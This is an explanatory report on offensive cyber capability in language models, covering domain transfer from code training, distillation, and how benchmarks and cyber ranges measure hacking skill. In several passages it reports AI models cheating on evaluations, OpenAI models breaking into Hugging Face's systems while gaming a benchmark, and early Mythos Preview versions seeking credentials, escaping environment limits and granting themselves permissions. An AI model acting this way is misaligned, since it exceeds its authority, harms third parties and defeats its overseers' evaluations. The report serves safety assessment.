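# Offensive cyber capability in language models: transfer from code training and through distillation

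## How a model can learn to hack without being taught to

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to break into or damage computer systems. Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate a computer through typed commands. By the spring of 2026, at least one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

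That statement raises two questions. The first is whether training on one kind of task, such as ordinary programming, can produce skill at another, such as hacking (domain transfer). The by-product claim is that offensive cyber capability arises from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without any training aimed at it. The second question is whether the skill can pass from one model to another through text, when a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers.

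If hacking skill is a by-product of learning to program, a developer cannot keep a first-rate programming model from being a capable attacker simply by leaving hacking out of its training data. A company that keeps its model's weights secret may also gradually pass the skill to other models through the answers it sells, if the skill can be learned from text.

### Where security material enters training

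Developers train a language model in stages, and security material can enter at any of them.

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it better predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. Much of this text comes from the web and from public code repositories, where programmers store software and the history of every change to it. Nobody has to add hacking material on purpose, because the web already holds security manuals, discussions of old attacks and write-ups by people who found flaws. It also holds solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that some of language models' success on these puzzles may come from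 exposure to published solutions.

Some developers then continue this kind of training on a narrower selection of text, a step often called mid-training. *MiST* (2026) describes this step for cybersecurity. Its developers gathered a small, dense collection of security documents and used it to generate new training examples instead of training the model on the raw documents. They mixed in unrelated data to preserve the model's general abilities.

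Supervised fine-tuning comes later. The model sees requests paired with good responses and learns to produce similar ones. The responses may be polite answers to everyday questions or an expert's work through an attack. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) produced simulated records of an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions with software tools) solving capture-the-flag challenges, and trained models on them without setting up the machines that the agent was supposedly attacking.

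In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, an automatic check or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A programming exercise might reward code that passes its tests, and a hacking exercise might reward recovering the hidden text. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI deliberately trained the company's gpt-oss model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, to estimate how dangerous someone with bad intentions could make it after its release.

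Coding exercises unrelated to security may still teach a model habits that an attacker needs. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, it would typically read the code, guess where a flaw might be, run the program to test the guess, and add debugging code as needed. Programmers do much the same when they look for ordinary bugs. This overlap makes domain transfer plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the skill comes from transfer, because a model trained on the public web has also learned a fair amount about hacking directly.

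### Learning from another model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own systems. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student on the teacher's internal activations as well as its answers. An outsider has only the text the teacher returns, but that can be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher. The report adds that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that already has the skill, but that it can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, including those of closed models.

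Synthetic data is training data written by a model. The most prized kind is probably the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces on the way to its answer, because it shows a student model how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Providers now mostly hide these traces or show only a summary, but outsiders still try to extract them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, whose operators manipulated exchanges with OpenAI's models to make the models reproduce their hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Distilling a provider's model without permission is called adversarial distillation.

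*Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists coding among the skills that unauthorised distillers seek. It warns that copying this skill could increase cybersecurity risk, because the student gains strong coding ability but learns little of the teacher's safety training. If hacking skill is a by-product of coding skill, a student might pick up some ability to attack from answers about ordinary programming, none of which would alarm a reader. The brief raises this as a risk but does not measure it.

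### From a flaw to an attack

"Hacking" covers several achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a snack machine's software multiplies the price by the number of items the customer types in, without checking that the number is positive. The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that somebody might be able to use to their advantage. If a customer types minus one for a two-euro snack, the display shows a total of minus two euros. That input is a proof of concept because it shows that the flaw is real and that a user can trigger it, although the customer hasn't gained anything yet. If the machine then pays out two euros and she takes them, she has an exploit, a working use of the flaw to get something she wants. In real attacks, the goal is more often to run one's own code on somebody else's computer.

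A model can complete one step of an attack and fail at the next. Carlini and colleagues report a case in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers restructured the code around it. Human reviewers and automated testing missed it for 16 years before Mythos Preview found it and showed that a specially made video could crash the program. The researchers judged that it would be hard to turn the crash into a working exploit. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did succeed with attacks that start from an ordinary user's account on the machine and end in full control.

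Those successes often required combining several flaws, since one flaw may only let an attacker read a little memory and another may only let him write to it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and assemble them into a complete attack. So "the model broke into a server" is a stronger claim than "the model found a hundred bugs", and cyber benchmarks differ in which steps they score.

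### Can it, will it, and who may use it

Three properties of a model are easy to confuse. Capability is what the model can do when it tries. Disposition is what it will do, either when a user asks or when it is pursuing a goal with little supervision. Access is who may use the model, and with which tools and permissions.

A model that refuses every request for help with an attack may still be able to hack. It may have acquired the skill in pretraining and learned to refuse much later, from examples of refusals. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of safety training as a change to surface behaviour that leaves the underlying capability in place, and notes that further training can undo it. A tester who sends the model a thousand such requests and records a thousand refusals has therefore measured only its willingness to help, and its capability could still be as high as any other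 model's.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) makes the same division, stating that an assessment of offensive cyber risk has to test both the breadth of a model's security knowledge and its willingness to use that knowledge in real attacks. To measure capability alone, a tester has to remove willingness as a factor. The UK government's AI Security Institute accordingly specifies that Mythos Preview attacked test networks when explicitly directed to and given the network access it needed. Those results show what the model could do under instruction, but not how often it would attack unprompted.

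An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's disposition can cause trouble separately from its capability. OpenAI reported that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes the models' choice to do this from their ability to do it. It treats the choice as very important and argues that earlier test results had given good reason to expect the ability.

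A developer can also change a model's disposition and who has access to it without changing its capability rating. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for security professionals. The change users would notice, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), was the drop in refusals. OpenAI rated both this model and GPT-5.6 Sol "High" on its internal scale of cyber capability, below the top level, "Critical". The "High" band is broad, so a shared rating does not prove equal skill. The two models differed in who could use them and for what. The Next Web reports that users of the programme offering the cyber model must pass identity checks, accept monitoring and sign legal attestations. It also observes that OpenAI's framework governs capability but leaves open who gets access.

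Protections also target capability, disposition or access. Removing hazardous material from the training data, or erasing a skill after training, aims to limit capability. Training a model to refuse targets disposition, and identity checks restrict access. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model's parameters, so the developer loses control of access at release, and a user with modest resources can train the refusals away. The developer's earlier choices then limit only the model's capability. The Decoder quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that the growing cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

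### What "no cyber-specific data" could mean

The claim that a model's hacking ability is a by-product holds only if nobody taught the model to hack. That condition is surprisingly hard to define, as an everyday event in software development shows.

A programmer notices that her program copies incoming data into a reserved stretch of memory without checking that the data will fit. She adds a line that compares the two lengths and saves the change to the repository with the note "fix length check". The saved change, called a commit, is ordinary code. Public repositories receive thousands like it, and a developer who wants a model to write careful programs has good reason to train it on them. But a model can also learn about the vulnerability from the commit, which contains both the faulty code and the repaired code. The difference between them shows exactly what an attacker could have abused.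 Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" when they explain why a flaw stays dangerous after a fix appears, on machines where the fix hasn't been installed.

A model developer also cannot easily separate such commits into security fixes and ordinary ones. In the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's developers explain that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. They therefore assign a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to any bug fix they identify as potentially security-related, and they concede that they will miss some. If the people who maintain the code cannot always tell which fixes matter for security, a filter run over billions of lines of other people's code will not do much better.

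"No cyber-specific data" can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, the training data contained no security content at all, which rules out write-ups, vulnerability notices and every commit that fixes an exploitable bug. This is almost certainly false of any model that learned from public code at scale. On the weak reading, the developer did no training aimed at attack, though the data may have contained any amount of security content. This could be true even of a model trained on every security blog on the web, and it is harder for an outsider to check because it depends on the developer's intent.

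Much training falls between deliberate cyber training and ordinary code training. Rewarding a model for repairing memory bugs is defensive in intent, but the model must usually find and understand a flaw before it can repair it. *CyberFactory* (2026) turned public vulnerability records into training tasks that included writing patches, producing proofs of concept and answering security questions. A patch written for one of those tasks is deliberate cyber training, while a programmer's length check scraped along with millions of other commits is not, even though the text might be identical. A developer who trained a model only on patching could truthfully deny having trained it to attack, but many people would take the denial to mean that the model had not learned skills useful for attacks.

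Harmless and dangerous security text are also hard to separate automatically. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) presents a method that flags hazardous passages in training text with a special marker. For cybersecurity, it sorts sentences into hands-on offensive material and conceptual or defensive discussion. The method needed extra harmless security text, which the biology version did not need, because harmless and dangerous knowledge are more alike in security. Without the extra text, the model tended to refuse innocent questions.

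People also confuse the two readings when they repeat a claim. Anthropic said it did not "explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities, which is the weak reading. DeepLearning.AI's news item *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported this as Anthropic not having trained the model on security-related tasks, which would rule out training on defensive tasks too. In the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a researcher doubts even the weak reading and suspects, without direct evidence, that deliberate reinforcement learning was behind the jump in cyber skill.

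Carlini and colleagues do not claim that the training data was free of security content. They acknowledge that the model could conceivably have drawn on prior knowledge of the older, published bugs it exploited, though they doubt it did, and they prefer to test it on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. A zero-day cannot have been in the training data, so a model that finds one is not recalling that particular bug, but it may have learned what such bugs look like from the many thousands of similar ones that programmers have already fixed in public.

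## Measuring offensive cyber capability and its transfer

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data, so most of their evidence about a model's hacking skill comes from tests. To show that the skill transferred from some other kind of training, a researcher has to compare the model's test scores from before and after that training. The value of this comparison depends on the quality of the test, and the tests in use measure quite different things.

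### Questions, puzzles and real flaws

The easiest test to run is a quiz of hundreds of questions, with the answers scored automatically. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as a common technique for assessing capabilities quickly. A long quiz gives a stable score because luck on any one question has little effect. But it measures knowledge, and a model that can explain what a missing length check does can still fail to find one in a large program. Guessing also inflates the score, since a model that guesses at random gets about 25% when every question offers four answers.

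Capture-the-flag puzzles require the model to act, and scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the hidden text or does not. Cybench has 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions, and NYU CTF Bench has 200 from an annual competition that New York University hosts. The best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Some of those scores cover only a subset of the puzzles.

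Puzzles leave out much of what makes real attacks hard. A puzzle always has a solution, and its designer removes most of the irrelevant material a real attacker would have to search through. No defenders are watching, so a model can make any number of noisy attempts. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, cited lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring as reasons for the institute's move away from public puzzles.

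CyberGym tests models on about 1,500 real vulnerabilities that the maintainers of open-source programs have already fixed. The model receives the old code and a short description of the flaw, and must write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This measures whether a model can find a described flaw in a large, unfamiliar program, but not whether it would have noticed the flaw without the description.

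ExploitBench and ExploitGym cover exploit development, where a model must turn a flaw into a working attack. A model with a high CyberGym score could still do badly on them. For example, Mythos Preview's video that crashed FFmpeg would count as a success by CyberGym's standard but not as an exploit.

### Simulated networks

In a cyber range, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Experts at the AI Security Institute build their ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged in a chain that starts when the attacker first gains access. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

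Counting steps gives partial credit, which is useful for comparing weaker models. A model that completes twelve steps has done better than one that completes five, even if neither finishes the attack. But a model that gets stuck at step twelve never attempts step thirteen, which it might have found easy. Something similar happened to Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on industrial control equipment. The model failed to complete the range, but the AI Security Institute pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

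The institute's early ranges also had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because experts had laid out the chain, there was always at least one route for a model to find.

### Zero Energy

The institute designed a harder range, Zero Energy, to remove some of these advantages. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can, on its own, discover and exploit an attack path in a company network where nobody deliberately planted one. The institute spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

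Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate account-management systems for the company's corporate, management and research divisions. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The model starts without a login, on a computer connected to the network and equipped with security-testing tools. Its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

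On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

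GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. None of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour.

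A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but the institute called their position "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an attacker had already got inside. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. Mathur reports that the next version will test both starting positions.

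The defences were also incomplete. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. The institute had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well on its simulated machines. That may have mattered because the goal of the test was to recover a credential. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most companies. Some of these simplifications would have made the attack harder, since forgotten equipment often gives an attacker a way in.

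AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports results for models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so it does not show what the public could get the released versions to do. The results may still understate the models' capability, because the institute thinks a better agent set-up, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

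Other tests show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but a more gradual one than the jump from no successes to nothing but successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on FrontierCyber, a private set of challenges on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, and neither model solved any Elite challenges. On another private test, which requires a full attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

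The two sets of results are compatible. A range that counts only the final goal gives no credit for partial progress, so a fairly modest improvement can turn constant failure into constant success if it gets the model past the last obstacle. For the same reason, Zero Energy would be a poor measure of transfer into a small model, which would probably score zero both before and after training, whatever it had learned.

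### How a score can mislead

A model may fail a test because it refuses to try. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model, safe code and asked for versions with a specified flaw that exposes a database to an attacker's commands. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request, while the smallest, with 3 billion, hardly ever refused. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have given the largest model a score of zero and concluded that it was the least capable of the three.

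The researchers then removed the refusals and repeated the test. The largest model now produced the flaw 88–97% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 89–90%, but the smallest managed only 25–48% because it lacked the skill. The experiment covers one kind of flaw, in one programming language and one family of models, and writing a flaw into a short program is much easier than attacking a network. It still clearly shows that a model that refuses more can be more capable. Refusal also depended heavily on context. The middle-sized model refused 73% of requests about one collection of programs and only 5% about another, so testing with only one collection could have given a very different impression of it.

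A high score can also mislead if the model saw the answers in training. Players publish solutions to Cybench's puzzles, and Irregular notes that some older models' scores were lowered to correct for this. The company also keeps private tasks designed to avoid overlap with published ones. On the hardest of these, the average success rate stayed near zero until mid-2025 and rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise on public tests, though outsiders can't inspect the private tasks to check how different they are.

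This problem makes the by-product claim especially hard to test. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large collection of code that happens to include programs that solve old capture-the-flag puzzles. The model's puzzle score rises, and the developer reports domain transfer from ordinary code training, when the model has only memorised some answers. Private tasks help with this, but they can't show what kind of training produced a real improvement. Irregular attributes the recent rise in scores on its own tasks to a combination of better reasoning, better-curated training data and better software around the model.

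Models can also succeed by cheating during the test itself. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a solution.

Test results also depend on the token budget. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. Attacking a network takes a large number of tokens because the model has to read the output of every command and reason about what to try next. In February 2026, the institute estimated how quickly models were progressing by the length of cyber task, in human working time, that they could complete with 80% reliability. This length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but the estimate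 assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. Even the $50 run must have used about 22 million, if its tokens cost about the same on average. If the AI Security Institute had applied the smaller limit to Zero Energy, it would very probably have recorded twelve failures. A larger limit may still be too low. On the earlier ranges, the institute allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

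The software around a model also affects what it can do. An agent set-up, or scaffold, lets the model run commands, read the results and continue without a person typing each request. A model that can only chat relies on its user for these steps. RAND, an American research institute, tested whether chatbots helped people solve capture-the-flag challenges. Participants, who included novices and fairly technical users, had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. They generally struggled, almost never solved the harder challenges, and gained no statistically significant benefit from the AI.

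In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running its models as agents. They used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, gave them simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

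The retest used newer models as well as an agent set-up, so the set-up may not account for the whole improvement. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to run the 2026 models as chatbots or the 2025 models inside Claude Code. The retest does show that results from chatbots in 2025 were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with an agent less than a year later. Another source of error was that one model used progress a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. Testers who compare models need to give each one a fresh copy of the target.

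Sperisen and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation, meaning that nearly every strong model solves nearly every task. They want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. AI may strengthen defenders too, and a test with only an attacker cannot measure this.

### How much of a teacher's skill a student picks up

When a developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, the rise in the student's score doesn't show how much of the teacher's skill it has acquired. Twelve extra points would be a lot if the teacher were only fifteen points ahead, and much less if it were sixty ahead. Researchers can express the gain as a share of the original distance between the two models, called the gap recovered:

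gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks before training and 22% afterwards, while its teacher solves 70%. The student started 60 points behind and gained 12, so it recovered 12/60, or 20%, of the gap. Recovery would be 0% if the student's score had not changed and 100% if it had matched the teacher's.

Any error in the three scores carries over into this figure. Suppose the teacher can solve 70% of the tasks but refuses half of those, so it scores 35%. A student that starts at 10% then appears to be 25 points behind instead of 60, and a 12-point gain appears to close 48% of the gap instead of 20%. Refusals can also distort the student's scores. Further training sometimes weakens a model's safety training, so a student may rise from 10% to 22% partly because it has stopped refusing tasks it could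 already do. A careful tester counts refusals separately for the teacher and for the student before and after training.

Even if the scores are accurate, a student's gain may have little to do with the subject of its training data. Almost any extra training could teach it to format its commands correctly or to keep trying for longer. To help rule this out, researchers can train a control student from the same starting model, in the same way and on the same amount of data, but on an unrelated subject. For example, to test whether a teacher's programming answers transfer hacking skill, they could train the control on the same teacher's answers about history.

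Suppose the control student rises from 10% to 16%. Then six of the first student's twelve points probably came from the extra training itself, and only the other six, a tenth of the original gap, came from the programming answers. If the control also reaches 22%, there is no evidence that the subject of the answers mattered. The control could also get worse, since models often forget things during further training. If it falls to 7%, the programming answers added 15 points, or 25% of the gap, and the before-and-after comparison would have understated their effect.

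Researchers can study domain transfer in the same way by training three copies of a model on equal amounts of unrelated text, ordinary code and security material, respectively. They can estimate the effect of code training by comparing the code copy with the unrelated-text copy, and what cyber-specific training adds by comparing the security copy with the code copy. The estimate for code would include anything the model learned from security fixes in the ordinary code, unless the researchers managed to remove them all.

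All of these differences are uncertain when the test is small. On a set of 50 tasks, scores of 10% and 22% mean 5 and 11 solved tasks, a difference of only six. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the usual 95% margin on the 12-point difference is about 14 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 26 points. If we also treat the teacher's 70% score as exact, the share of the gap recovered could be anywhere from roughly −4% to 44%. Subtracting a control student's gain widens the range further, because the control's score is also uncertain.

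Researchers can get more evidence from the same tasks by comparing results task by task. A student that still solves its original five tasks and adds six new ones gives better evidence of learning than one that loses three and gains nine, though both end up with eleven. Repeating each task several times also helps, because models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But repetition can't make 50 tasks representative of hacking in general, which requires a larger and more varied set. With CyberGym's roughly 1,500 tasks, the margin of error on a single score of 22% shrinks to about two percentage points.

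Small differences in published results should be interpreted cautiously. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17% on Hard challenges and 14% on Easy ones, which probably reflects chance or imperfect difficulty labels rather than greater skill at hard problems. The Zero Energy result is very consistent but comes from a single network. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts make it likely that its true success rate on that network, under those conditions, is above about 78%. They don't support a similar estimate for any other network, and neither would more tests on this one.

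## The argument that hacking skill is a by-product of coding skill

The by-product argument runs roughly as follows. Breaking into software consists largely of reading code, working out what a program will do, testing guesses and persisting after failures. General training makes models better at all of this. Models' scores on hacking tests have risen even though nobody trained them to hack. Further general progress will therefore make models better attackers, whatever their developers intend.

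Carlini and colleagues stated this argument clearly in April 2026. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they wrote, and they attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic is in a position to know what it explicitly trained the model to do, but it could establish what caused the capabilities only with a controlled training comparison.

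The UK's AI Security Institute was more cautious when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute wrote that if offensive capability is emerging as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* left out the "if" and presented the by-product idea as the institute's own view of a trend. The condition matters because tests of a finished model measure its offensive skill without showing how it acquired that skill.

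### What a model could learn from code alone

Some hacking is ordinary reasoning about programs. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had been in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The code checked one end of a range of numbers but not the other, which was normally harmless. A later step could crash the machine, but only if a single number was both below one limit and above another. The model worked out that both comparisons could be true because computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large. A human reader would probably have thought the combination impossible and moved on. A programmer investigating an unexplained crash might reason the same way the model did.

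Persistence also mattered, and much of it came from Anthropic paying for repeated runs. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

Writing an exploit draws more heavily on what other attackers have already worked out. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a mostly mechanical process of chaining together well-understood building blocks, and they credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". They point out that this is a reasonable description of most human experts too. It also means that part of the skill is knowledge about security, which a model doesn't get just by becoming a better programmer.

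To separate the two, suppose a model has read all the software ever written, with every comment that mentions an attacker removed, but no writing about security, such as manuals, vulnerability notices or accounts of attacks. The model then reads a program that reserves space for a customer's name of up to 100 characters but copies in any name it receives without checking the length.

The model could handle this problem through normal debugging. It would probably notice the missing check, because it has read millions of programs that include one. It knows the rules of the programming language, so it could work out that the 101st character will land in memory the program is using for something else. It could trace the name back to a form that anyone can fill in. Then it could enter a very long name, watch the program crash and write a fix.

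The model could also work out that the extra characters replace whatever the program had stored next to the name. If the program relies on that information later, whoever typed the name can influence what the program does. A good reasoner could get this far unaided, but it would need a reason to try. In ordinary programming, someone who enters a 101-character name has a long name or has made a mistake, and the crash is a nuisance. Security work also considers people who choose the worst possible input on purpose. The model might infer that such people exist because software is full of passwords, permission checks and encryption, which would make little sense without them.

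The model would lack much of what human attackers have learned from experience. It wouldn't know which kinds of mistake tend to be serious, so it would struggle to decide which of a hundred suspicious passages of code to examine first. It wouldn't know the standard methods for turning a small memory error into control of a machine, or for getting past the defences of modern operating systems. It might reinvent some of these methods, but human specialists took decades to develop them, learning from one another's published work.

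One of Mythos Preview's attacks on the Linux kernel seems to have needed both recalled security knowledge and reasoning. At one point the model used what Carlini and colleagues call a standard technique for that situation, which it could have recalled from security writing. Later, a defence blocked most of what the model was trying to read, and it found a way to continue using only what the defence still allowed, which looks more like reasoning. The whole attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

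Our imaginary model would also lack conventions that have little to do with attacking but still affect how useful it seems. One example is the set of rules for rating a flaw's severity, which security professionals agreed on and nobody could derive from code. Mythos Preview rated the severity of the flaws it found, and expert reviewers agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports.

The thought experiment suggests that a model trained only on code would come much closer to a normally trained model at finding flaws than at exploiting them. No developer has trained a large model this way, although researchers have made rougher comparisons with smaller models. The by-product claim is therefore more plausible for discovery than for exploitation. This is a difficulty for the claim, because Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation.

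### How a general improvement can look like a new skill

Few people dispute that general training improves a model's programming and reasoning, but it is less obvious how a general improvement could produce such a sudden jump in hacking skill. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

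A sharp rise in a model's success at exploits needn't involve a new skill. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, the model has the same chance p of completing each one, and a single failure ruins the attempt. Its chance of success is then p²⁰, which is about 1% when p is 80%, 12% when p is 90%, 36% when p is 95%, and 67% when p is 98%. Real models can go back and try again, so the true figures would differ, but a modest gain in reliability at each step can still turn almost certain failure into frequent success.

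Tests that give credit for smaller achievements show a much smaller improvement between the same two models. On CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a described flaw, the success rate rose from 67% to 83%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the average number of steps completed in the 32-step attack on a company network rose from 16 to 22, but the number of complete attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts.

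The Firefox result is also narrow. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When testers removed these, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, but across the whole exercise it used four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which normally limits the damage that a compromised web page can do. The 181 successes are therefore stronger evidence of reliability than of versatility, and general training could well provide that reliability.

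### Did scores rise without training aimed at them?

The premise that nobody trained the models to hack is the hardest to check, because outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says it filtered the data but does not list the subjects it removed. This description would fit a model with no deliberate security training, but it would also fit one trained on a private dataset made up entirely of worked solutions to hacking exercises.

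The training data included some security writing. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs for exploiting them. The claim of "no cyber-specific data" can therefore be true of this model only in the weak sense that nobody designed any of its training to teach attacks.

Training can also teach hacking by accident, because reinforcement learning strengthens high-scoring behaviour even when the designers didn't foresee it. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview, while trying to complete ordinary tasks, sometimes searched for login credentials or tried to get around the limits of their working environment or give themselves extra permissions. While monitoring training, Anthropic had seen loosely similar cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating.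 If some of those attempts raised the model's score, training was rewarding it for a kind of hacking. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it did not explicitly train the model to hack, but the skill would not be a by-product of better programming.

It's hard to tell how much a model would learn this way. The weaknesses in a training environment may be few and easy to exploit, and a model that repeats the same trick thousands of times gets little varied practice. Such training might also make a model more inclined to break rules without making it much better at breaking them. Accidental practice probably doesn't explain most of Mythos Preview's skill, but there isn't enough public information to rule out a meaningful contribution.

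Claude Opus 5, a later model released in July, provides better evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and says its cyber skill "likely" comes from general gains. That description is broader than the statement about Mythos Preview, since "cyber tasks" seems to include defensive ones. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from both Opus 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8, yet Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. If Anthropic trained neither model for cyber tasks, such training can't explain the improvement.

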